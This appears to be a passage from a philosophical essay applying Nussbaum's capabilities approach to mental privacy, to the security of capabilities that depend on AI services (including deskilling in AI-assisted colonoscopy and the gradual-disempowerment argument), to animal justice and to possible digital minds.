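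UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. One reason for a global standard is that data about people's mental states can cross borders in milliseconds. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, who had warned that the law did not protect people from involuntary mind-reading, co-led the expert group that drafted the Recommendation, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. The Recommendation is not binding (UN News, 2025), so each country still has to decide what to put into law.

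### Four definitions of mental privacy

Whether mental privacy is a new requirement depends on what the term means. Lena, a hypothetical bus driver, is above all ten of Nussbaum's thresholds.

| Mental privacy means that | Effect on Nussbaum's list |
|---|---|
| Officials may not scan Lena's brain without good legal grounds | Spells out an existing item |
| Nobody may ever scan her brain against her will | Raises a threshold |
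| She controls the recordings that any device makes of her brain | Raises a threshold |
| She controls everything that anyone infers about her mind | Adds a separate requirement |

Nussbaum's tenth capability, control over one's environment, already includes freedom from unwarranted search. If the police need good grounds to search Lena's house, they presumably need them to scan her brain too, so protection against unjustified official scans adds nothing new to the list.

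An absolute ban would go further and stop the police even if they had a warrant. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe supports such a ban, even for national security cases. Ienca and Andorno are less sure. Many countries allow compulsory genetic tests of suspects, and a brain scan is painless. But a suspect also has a right not to testify against herself, and Farahany points out that people could incriminate themselves silently as well as aloud.

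The scan's accuracy also matters. A research group linked to a company that sells brain-based lie detection reported about 90% accuracy. If the police scanned 1,000 bus passengers to find a single liar, a test that was wrong about one honest person in ten would wrongly flag about 100 people. That is a strong objection to scanning crowds, but a weaker one to scanning a suspect when there is other evidence against her.

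Suppose Lena's employer fits her bus with a system like one that NASA and Jaguar were developing, which would measure a driver's brainwaves and vibrate the wheel or pedals when her concentration lapsed. She agrees because she needs the job. The company stores the recordings, though nobody has searched her in the usual sense. Ienca and Andorno's right to mental privacy is meant to protect brain data like this, which devices record and companies may share. Giving Lena control over the recordings would raise the threshold for control over her environment, since freedom from searches would no longer be enough to meet it.

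Finally, suppose the employer uses software to estimate Lena's mood from her voice on the radio. No device has recorded her brain, so Ienca and Andorno's right does not apply. Chile's amendment probably doesn't either, at least if "derived from" brain activity means derived from a recording of it. A right to control every inference about her mind would cover this case. It would be a separate requirement, because Lena could lack that control and still be above all ten existing thresholds.

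This threshold would also be extremely hard to meet, since people infer one another's moods all the time. If a future had only a 20% chance of meeting it, independently of the rest, the chance of meeting every threshold would fall from 35% to 7%. A more reasonable version would cover only inferences that employers, insurers and officials use against people, but equal treatment and fair access to work already cover much of that.

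Justifying a separate threshold for mental privacy requires showing that Lena loses something even if none of her other capabilities suffer. Suppose a company secretly infers her every mood but never tells anyone or acts on it. If she found out, she might become afraid to let her mind wander, and the thresholds for thought and practical reason would cover that harm. If she never finds out, her life goes on as before. Anyone who thinks she has still lost something that dignity requires has a reason to add mental privacy to the list, much like Nussbaum's reason for including play.

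Ienca and Andorno suggest that loss might be a loss of privacy, which they describe as an ability as well as a right because people normally choose which of their thoughts to reveal. Brain recordings can bypass that choice. Nobody needed to include this ability in a list of capabilities before there was a way to take it away.

### Do more rights weaken each one?

Critics of new rights worry about "rights inflation". If people call everything desirable a human right, others may start to see all human rights as wishful thinking, and governments may neglect the most important ones. Ienca and Andorno take this worry seriously and cite two sets of tests for new rights. Under Nickel's tests, a proposed right must address a common and serious threat to some very important good, impose burdens that are justifiable and no larger than necessary, and be feasible to secure in most countries. Under the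 legal scholar Philip Alston's, it must, among other things, have wide international agreement, be precise enough to create identifiable duties, and not merely repeat existing law.

Ienca and Andorno believe their proposals pass. But a right to mental privacy is hard to make both precise and original. A ban on unjustified official scans is fairly precise but largely repeats existing protections. A right to control every inference about one's mind would be new, but it is far too vague. A right to control recordings of one's brain seems to best meet both requirements.

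The main reply to the critics is that people may not be protected from threats nobody has named. In genetics, for example, new technology led to the right not to know one's own genetic information, which earlier lawyers had no reason to consider. Even a right that only spells out an existing one can help, because a judge or official may not otherwise realise that the old right applies. Chile's experience gives this reply some support, since the health authority found its usual powers didn't cover the headset, but the Court could still act. It also shows that naming a right doesn't determine who will enforce it.

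Both sides could be correct about the effects. Suppose that naming mental privacy raises the chance of meeting the threshold for control over one's environment from 90% to 95%. The chance of meeting all ten thresholds then rises from 35% to 37%, even though the list has more words. But if the new right also distracts officials, so that the chance of meeting each of the other nine falls from 90% to 89%, the chance of meeting all ten falls to 33%. The gain disappears once the chance for each of the other nine falls by about half a percentage point.

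## Keeping capabilities secure when AI systems provide them

Requiring that people can rely on keeping their capabilities makes a standard harder to meet, as adding an item to the list does. Wolff and de-Shalit think capability theorists have paid too much attention to whether people are free to achieve a functioning and too little to whether they are free to sustain it. Nussbaum agrees that a government must give people capabilities they can count on for the future, and calls this capability security.

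Wolff and de-Shalit borrow an example from Sen. In the Sundarbans, a forest in India and Bangladesh, very poor people collect wild honey to sell in the city, and tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. On any given day a honey gatherer may be healthy and have enough to eat, but he has to risk his life to feed his family. This counts as a disadvantage because he has no reasonable alternative, whereas a rich man who climbs mountains for fun may run the same risk without being disadvantaged.

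Insecurity can also do harm when the feared loss never happens. A tenant who might be evicted may sleep badly, take a second job to build up savings, or put off having children. *On Fertile Functionings*, Wolff and de-Shalit's reply to Nussbaum, therefore counts freedom from this kind of worry as part of security. But Nussbaum says a government hasn't provided security if it merely "bewitches" people into believing they have it. She asks how far each capability is protected from markets and power politics. A constitution that is hard to amend can help, but only if people can get to court and have good reason to trust the judges.

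Wolff and de-Shalit reject multiplying how well someone is doing by the chance that it will last, because this hides the difference between a high, insecure income and a lower, secure one. Suppose one worker has an even chance each month of earning £4,000 or nothing, and another always earns £2,000. Their expected incomes are the same, but if a decent life costs £1,500 a month, the second worker can always afford it and the first falls short half the time.

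### Ten capabilities over a century

If capabilities have to last, a society must meet each threshold in every period. Suppose it meets all ten today, and each capability has a 99% chance of lasting through any given decade. One capability then has a 90% chance of lasting a century. If losses are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that all ten last a century is

0.99¹⁰ˣ¹⁰ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

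So a society that looks very safe in any one decade will probably lose something within a hundred years.

Repair changes this a great deal. In the next table, the society has a fixed chance of restoring any lost capability in each later decade.

| Chance of repairing a loss, per decade | Meets all ten after 100 years | Meets all ten after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 52% | 39% |
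| 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

Losses accumulate until almost nothing is left if they are never repaired. A 50% chance of repair stops this accumulation, so the risk over a thousand years is hardly greater than over a hundred.

However, the table shows only whether the society meets the thresholds at the end of the century. The chance that it never loses any capability along the way is 37% in every row. If a school closes for ten years and then reopens, the children who missed out will already have grown up.

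A backup is better than a repair because it can prevent the shortfall. Suppose each capability has a substitute that takes over in nine failures out of ten. The chance of losing a given capability then drops from 1% to 0.1% per decade, and the chance of going a century without losing any capability rises from 37% to 90%.

### When the provider withdraws the service

People can now get medical advice, tutoring and a kind of companionship from AI systems. AI may also fund their incomes one day, if governments tax the profits from AI and share out the money. Relying on AI can make a capability insecure in three ways. The provider may withdraw the service, people may lose the skills they would need to manage without it, or they may lose the bargaining power that made institutions serve them.

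A provider can withdraw an AI service suddenly. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. An Italian user could do nothing to keep ChatGPT available, whereas Vasanti could keep her SEWA loan by working and paying on time. Few people needed a chatbot to reach any of Nussbaum's thresholds in 2023, so this example shows how easily a service can disappear, but not how much harm that does.

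A medical trial gives a better idea of what people lose. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. The doctors worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

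| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. The less experienced doctors only appear to have kept some of their gain, because those who found the fewest polyps did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change from the first phase to the last. Patients therefore lost the improvement when the software was taken away, but were probably about as well off as before it was introduced.

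They were no worse off partly because the clinics still had doctors who could do the job without AI. A hospital that had used AI to cut its staff would have had fewer people to fall back on.

### When people lose the skill

Internal capabilities can fade without use, and some evidence suggests that this can happen to doctors who use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often Polish doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies they did without AI before and after AI became part of their routine. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

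The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived. Busier doctors may have missed more. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that studies like this one do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

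The Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill, but it doesn't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed the same. The trial also measured something different from the Polish study, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors go back to working alone.

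That is reassuring about a permanent withdrawal but less so about a sudden one. When a system fails suddenly, doctors have been using it until shortly before, so the Polish study is closer to the situation their patients face.

Even if the Polish result is entirely due to AI, patients may be better off on average. Sánchez cites a randomised trial with 685 patients in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, the rate was 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. Suppose AI improves a hospital's detection rate as much as in the first trial, but its doctors' unaided rate falls by about a fifth, as in Poland, from 40.4% to 32%. The AI would have to be unavailable for more than 60% of colonoscopies before the hospital's overall rate fell below the original 40.4%.

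But suppose adequate care means finding adenomas in at least 35% of colonoscopies. Before AI, the hospital always met this threshold. Now it does much better on most days but falls below the threshold whenever the AI system is down, so care has become less secure even though its average level has risen.

The loss of skill may also be avoidable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, although it covered only six doctors. Hospitals could also have doctors do some procedures without AI to keep in practice.

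### When institutions no longer need people

People could lose their capabilities even if every AI system worked perfectly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people's interests largely because they need people. Firms need workers, and they make what workers want to buy. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

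If AI did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and use machines to keep order. They would then lose much less by neglecting their citizens, who would have less power to object. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of this relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In the more extreme version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food and land because AI-run businesses can pay more for them.

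Absolute disempowerment would put people below most of Nussbaum's thresholds. In the milder version, they might have excellent health care and plenty of leisure but no real political control, so the future would still be unacceptable by her standard. These benefits would also be insecure, because people would keep them only as long as whoever controlled the AI systems wanted them to.

No society has automated most of its work, so there can't be direct evidence yet. Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on evidence from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and so depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments tend to be less responsive to the public. But Oman has a lot of oil and has still provided social rights, which fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. The comparison is also imperfect because even an oil state needs people to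 run its ministries and police its streets.

Another reason for doubt is that governments already support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and people with profound disabilities. This suggests that institutions respond to moral beliefs as well as bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these people have relatives who work and vote. It is hard to know how much support would remain if nobody's work were needed.

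Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, the argument describes a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but people don't usually react to threatening technologies that way. People act on what they expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing power to AI could therefore cause serious political conflict long before AI could do most jobs.

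Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of the money influencing politics and public opinion, and they think firms and countries that hold back may lose out to those that don't. Jedlička seems right that these pressures aren't enough to make the outcome likely. But his argument shows only that events could take many courses, not that resistance would succeed. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so for resistance to succeed, people may have to secure their position while others still need their work.

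People may also stop learning the relevant skills before AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in training for jobs that AI looks likely to take over. If students stop training as radiologists for this reason, there may be nobody to step in when the AI fails, even though no radiologist has lost any skill.

### One provider for everything

Failures are more likely to coincide when one company provides many functionings. If all ten capabilities depend on a single provider with a 1% chance of failing each decade, the chance that all ten last a century is 90%, compared with 37% if each had its own independent provider with the same failure rate. The joint probability rises for the same reason in the shared-cause model.

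Relying on one company for everything would be a bad choice, even though it looks best by this number alone. The average number of capabilities lost in a century is about one in both cases, but with a single provider people lose either none or all ten. Someone who loses her income can still ask her doctor, her adviser and her friends for help. If they all depended on the same provider as her income, she would have nobody to ask, and the loss would be much harder to repair.

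### Dependence is normal

Nobody provides all of their own capabilities. When Wolff and de-Shalit asked interviewees about "complete independence", many rejected it or said that everyone depends on others to some extent, and only a few were enthusiastic. A woman with type 1 diabetes would die without insulin that other people make, but she still has the capability for bodily health as long as she can count on getting it.

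AI can also free people from worse kinds of dependence. Many of the poor people in the interviews said that being completely dependent on others was a great disadvantage. A blind man who needs his brother to read his letters may be more secure with a phone that reads them aloud, particularly if his brother is unreliable or pries. He is most secure with both the phone and a brother who is still willing to help. An AI system generally makes a capability more secure when it adds another way to achieve the functioning, and may make it less secure when it replaces the existing way.

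AI support could make breast cancer screening more or less secure. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez reviews, it raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the scan-reading workload by 44%. A health service short of radiologists could use the time saved to keep its screening programme going, or it could employ fewer radiologists and might then have too few when the AI system fails.

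### Does a functioning that AI provides count as a capability?

A person can have a capability even if she could not achieve the functioning without AI. Nussbaum's combined capabilities always depend partly on outside conditions, and a reliable AI service can be one of them, like a clinic or a road. For example, a villager whose only source of good medical advice is an AI system can have the capability for health.

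What the villager has to give up to use the AI's advice matters more. On Wolff and de-Shalit's account, an opportunity is genuine only if a person can use it without unreasonably sacrificing or risking their other functionings. If the villager can get advice only by letting a company read all his private messages, he doesn't have a genuine opportunity to be healthy, however good the advice is.

Some capabilities consist of doing things for oneself. Nussbaum lets a guardian vote for a woman with a profound cognitive disability, but only because the woman cannot develop enough ability to choose on her own. That reason would not justify an AI system making every decision for an adult who could have learned to make her own. Even if the system gave her a very good plan for her life, she would still lack practical reason, which is the ability to form such a plan herself.

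An AI tutor that teaches a girl to read gives her an ability she keeps even if the company that runs it closes. An assistant that reads everything to her gives her access to the same books, but only while it works. The assistant may be the best option for someone who cannot learn to read, but it would be a poor substitute for teaching someone who can learn.

Companionship is harder for AI to provide. A chatbot may comfort a lonely man and perhaps help him recover from grief. But if he has no real opportunity to live with other people as their equal, he is below the threshold for affiliation even if the chatbot never fails.

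## Separate lists for animals and for possible digital minds

Species differ in how much company they need. A lonely man might need a few friends, whereas a dolphin needs a pod of about 35 to 40 others, as Nussbaum told McCordick in *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights*. Some animals are loners. Nussbaum therefore thinks each species needs its own list of capabilities, with its own thresholds.

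### How Nussbaum draws up a list

Nussbaum extended her theory to animals in *Frontiers of Justice* and developed it further in *Justice for Animals* (2023). She holds that animals have dignity too, so each is entitled to a chance to live the life characteristic of its kind. *Martha Nussbaum*, an outline of the earlier book, lists some of what this includes: adequate food and exercise; freedom from pain, squalor, cruelty and fear; rewarding contact with other animals; and a chance to enjoy light and air in peace.

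Nussbaum (2017), in *Working with and for Animals*, criticises two better-known approaches. The lawyer Steven Wise seeks legal rights for apes, elephants, whales and dolphins because they are very like humans, an argument that doesn't help pigs and chickens. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer care about every animal that can suffer, but Nussbaum thinks they miss losses that cause no suffering. For example, an elephant who grew up alone may not long for a herd because she can't imagine one.

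Courts can already consider some painless losses. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that a Navy sonar programme broke the law. Nussbaum was struck by the court's reasons, which were that the noise could make whales stop communicating and looking for food, and could separate them from their calves.

Nussbaum draws up a list for a species by turning the ten human headings into questions, such as how long these animals normally live in the wild, what groups they form and how they play. She thinks most of the headings carry over, even political control, since an advocate can speak for an animal much as a guardian speaks for a young child. The details differ greatly, and for these she relies on scientists who have spent years with a species. In the Los Angeles Times' *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals* (2022), she writes that all nations would ideally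 agree on an enforceable constitution for each species.

### A list for elephants

Happy, a female Asian elephant, was about a year old when people took her from her herd. An animal-rights group later asked the New York courts to move her from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Martha C. Nussbaum in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2021) argued that the zoo was denying Happy an elephant's life. *Comparison of animal welfare assessment tools and methodologies* reports that wild elephants are highly social and spend about 80% of their time foraging.

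The table applies five of the ten headings to her, with thought and play sharing a row. The first two thresholds are Nussbaum's own minimums for a herd, and the other two are illustrations.

| Capability | Elephants in the wild | Possible threshold | Happy, according to the brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Females stay with their family herd for life | At least four females with their young | Alone for fourteen years |
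| Free movement | They move for up to twenty hours a day | 100 acres | An enclosure of one acre or less |
| Bodily health | They walk on rough, uneven ground | No major foot or joint disease | Lifts her feet, perhaps because they hurt |
| Thought and play | They spend most of the day foraging | Varied things to do, and a choice among them | Five kinds of behaviour, only two of them natural |

A hundred acres is far less than an elephant would use in the wild. A square of that size is about 0.4 miles across, and Nussbaum quotes an elephant expert who called 100 miles "a mere stroll". So even for Nussbaum, the threshold can be well below what is normal for the species.

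Area may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Relationships between housing and management factors and clinical health events in elephants* describes an earlier study of 255 elephants in 68 North American zoos, which found that variety and choice mattered more to their welfare than exhibit size alone. But that study compared zoos with one another, so it provides little evidence about the difference between an acre and open country.

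For bodily health, how many animals fall below the threshold depends mostly on how high it is set. In the most recent North American study that *Commonalities in Management and Husbandry Factors Important for Health and Welfare* cites, 67.4% of elephants had at least one foot problem and so would fall below a threshold of perfectly healthy feet. Only 8% of those elephants had major problems, so about 5% of all the elephants in the study would fall below a threshold of no major foot problems.

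Zoo officials said that Happy was healthy and well adjusted. Nussbaum replied that animals adapt to a reduced life and can discover new pleasures when offered a fuller one. Her best example is Shirley and Jenny, two former circus elephants who met again at a sanctuary after 22 years and became like mother and daughter. Their case shows that elephants can form close bonds late in life, but they had known each other before, whereas Happy had hardly known a herd. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled that Happy was not a legal person, with two judges dissenting.

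### Animals that don't fit the norm

A species list covers what most elephants need, but some individuals need something else. Nussbaum calls chimpanzees' learning sign language a "parlor trick" because they don't use it among themselves, so presumably no chimpanzee is entitled to lessons on her view. But suppose a chimpanzee raised by people signs to ask for food and company. If her keepers stopped responding, she would lose something important to her that no list for chimpanzees includes. It seems best to let an individual's history add to what she is owed but not reduce it. Otherwise, a zoo could isolate an elephant for years and then argue that she no longer needs a herd.

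Domestic animals raise a further problem, because it makes little sense to ask how they live in the wild. Dogs have lived with people for so long that human company is part of their form of life. People have also bred some dogs to have flat faces, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe, which is normal for their breed but not for dogs in general. The threshold for health should therefore be based on dogs in general, since breeders could otherwise lower it by breeding sicker dogs.

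### When one animal's capability is another's death

If a cat has to kill birds to live a cat's life, and birds are entitled to live out their own lives, no garden with both can meet both thresholds. In a 2022 essay in The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum tries to avoid this conflict by describing the cat's capability as using its predatory abilities without the pain of frustration, rather than as killing small birds. She prefers this more general description because a toy or a scratching post can satisfy it and the evidence doesn't suggest that cats are miserable without killing.

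This is sensible for cats, but describing capabilities in more general terms could make almost any conflict disappear. A zoo could justify giving an elephant a television instead of a herd by saying that she needs stimulation. Nussbaum's safeguard is to look for evidence of misery. But she also says that contentment is unreliable evidence, because animals don't miss what they have never known, and that could be true of an indoor cat. To use the safeguard consistently, she needs evidence from cats that have tried both ways of life.

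Nobody knows of a good substitute for hunting that would work for predators in the wild. The San Diego Zoo hides meatballs for its leopards to find, but the meat comes from other animals, and a reserve could do the same only by putting its predators in enclosures. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has speculated about engineering predation out of existence. Nussbaum rejects this because it doesn't respect the predators and because prey populations would grow out of control. For now she supports only small measures, such as ending tourism that stages kills for visitors and fencing New Zealand's songbirds off from rats and cats. She admits the fence shifts some of the killing to small animals outside it.

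The biologist Adam Wilkins objected to even this cautious view. In a letter to the Review, he complained that Nussbaum treats predators as "bad guys who need to be rehabilitated", and said that most animals live peacefully most of the time and mainly need large areas free of human interference. Nussbaum replied that she doesn't blame predators, and that setting aside 30–50% of the planet would itself take a massive human project. She seems right about the second point, but Wilkins could accept that people must decide how much land to protect and still want the animals there left alone.

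Others object to Nussbaum's focus on individual animals. Undark's *the case against animal individualism* (2023) criticises the urge to save them one at a time. Suppose wardens can save the last fifty birds of a species only by shooting thousands of goats that eat the plants they nest in. Someone who cares mainly about species will find the choice easy, but Nussbaum has to weigh the harm to every goat. She doesn't think a species can suffer injustice, though its survival usually matters to its members.

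### Which animals count

According to the same outline, *Martha Nussbaum*, an animal could qualify for justice in *Frontiers of Justice* by having any one of several capacities, such as feeling pleasure and pain or moving about. Adding capacities to such a list lets more beings qualify, whereas adding thresholds to a standard that requires meeting all of them can only make it harder to satisfy. Nussbaum now relies on sentience alone, which she defines as the ability to feel and to have a subjective perspective on the world.

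She also believes that insects are not sentient. When a reader, Perry Link, asked how she could justify spraying tsetse flies to protect other animals, she answered that this wasn't a tragic choice, because nobody can treat the flies unjustly. If she is wrong, far more animals have claims than she assumes, and ordinary farming wrongs enormous numbers of them.

Sentient animals may not all have the same claim to life. Nussbaum thinks death harms an animal by interrupting its projects, and she suspects that many fish live in the present and have none. If so, painless fishing may be permissible, and a fish's list would lack a threshold that a pig's has. The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed* objects that interrupted projects are too weak a reason to forbid killing for food, and an even weaker explanation of why murder is wrong. The objection is fair, since murdering a man is no less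 wrong if he has no plans.

### Does any AI system have welfare?

Digital minds are computer systems that are serious candidates for having welfare or rights. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers them largely hypothetical for now. According to the paper, current AI systems matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious.

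*AI Wellbeing* (2025) is much less sceptical. It argues that some existing language agents, which use a language model to make plans and act on them, have wellbeing according to many combinations of leading theories, though it doesn't claim to have proved this. Suppose an agent is trying to book a train ticket. On one view, to want something is just to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. On another, getting what you want makes your life go better. Together, these views imply that the agent is a little better off when it gets the ticket. Someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling will deny that the agent wants anything.

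Observing more of an agent's behaviour won't settle whether it matters morally, because people who disagree about that can agree about how it behaves. What it says about its feelings is also weak evidence, since a model trained on human writing might describe feelings whether or not it had any. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* notes that it is easier to tell which systems appear to matter morally than which ones do.

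Experts also disagree about whether welfare requires experience. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), some respondents thought an AI system could have welfare without it. One argument extends to software the philosopher Tom Regan's idea that animals are "subjects of a life". Respondents who thought experience was necessary said very little about other possible sources of welfare, so their written case is incomplete, though people could make better arguments than they do in brief survey answers. Nussbaum's theory requires sentience, so it would set no thresholds for a system with goals but no experience, however sophisticated the system was.

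### A mind with no species

Suppose a company one day builds a sentient digital mind called Ada to check tax returns. Nussbaum's questions about elephants don't work well for her:

- Ada has no normal lifespan. If the company pauses her for ten years, she doesn't age, but everyone she knew may have gone.
- The company can copy her. If it makes a million copies and each gets a vote, it may be able to decide elections. If they share one vote, each has far less than a human citizen.
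- The company can edit her. If she is lonely, it can remove her wish for company instead of finding her some.
- The company designed her to love checking tax returns, so she already has exactly what she wants.

Nussbaum can argue that Happy's contentment conceals a loss, because other elephants live in herds. If Ada is the first of her kind, we have no other life to compare hers with. She is like the flat-faced dog, except that we can't take the norm for her from a wider kind.

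One replacement for a species norm would be a short list of things that matter to almost any sentient being, such as freedom from suffering and some control over what it does. This would rule out a digital mind in constant pain, but we couldn't use it to judge whether Ada's life is good enough. Another replacement would be to restrict what her makers may do. They might have to let her learn about other ways of living, refuse work, and veto changes to her own wants. If Ada knew the alternatives and still preferred doing tax returns, we would have more reason to respect her preference, though her designers could also have built her to keep it.

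### More kinds, more conflicts

If each kind of being has ten thresholds, ten kinds have a hundred. The number of possible conflicts between kinds grows faster than the number of thresholds, because ten kinds form 45 pairs and a hundred kinds form 4,950. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of a conflict that no institution can resolve, the chance of avoiding every such conflict is 64% with ten kinds and practically zero with a hundred. Real conflicts are less evenly spread, since some kinds, such as camels and whales, never meet. But a single unavoidable conflict, such as the one between leopards and antelopes, already makes a conjunctive standard impossible to satisfy.

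There are at least three ways to respond. The table shows how each applies to wild leopards and to a laboratory that can develop a life-saving drug only by running painful tests on monkeys.

| | Leopards kill antelopes | The laboratory | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Require every threshold** | Fails | Fails with or without the tests | Perhaps no future passes |
| **Require only freedom from grave wrong** | Passes | Fails if the tests go ahead | Ignores harm that nobody inflicts |
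| **Weigh the claims** | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Needs exchange rates between kinds |

Nussbaum comes closest to requiring that every threshold be met. In her reply to Link, she says that when every option is wrong, people should choose the least harmful one and then work towards a world where nobody faces that choice. This is a reasonable hope for laboratories, because computer simulations might eventually replace tests on monkeys. An end to predation on the savannah is a very distant hope, and until then no future with wild leopards would be acceptable.

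Requiring only freedom from grave wrong avoids most of these conflicts, because people can usually refrain from several wrongs at once. A country can stop both caging hens and isolating elephants. This standard is also easier to apply to beings we don't understand, since we can refuse to torture Ada without knowing what a good life for her would be. But it would accept a future in which wardens with plenty of water watch antelopes die of thirst, which Nussbaum would call callous.

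Weighing claims can take the thirsty antelopes into account, but the claims of a very large group may outweigh all others. If every sentient being counts equally, a company could tilt any decision by making more copies of Ada. Sen's intersection approach would help where all reasonable weightings agree, as they probably do about letting hens out of cages when this adds a penny to the price of an egg. It would help much less with the monkeys, where reasonable weightings are more likely to disagree.

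A society could also combine these responses by treating freedom from grave wrong as the minimum for every kind of being and weighing claims only among the options that meet it. A warden could then decide how to share a water hole between cattle and antelopes, but nobody could justify torturing one mind by pointing to the pleasure of a million copies of another.
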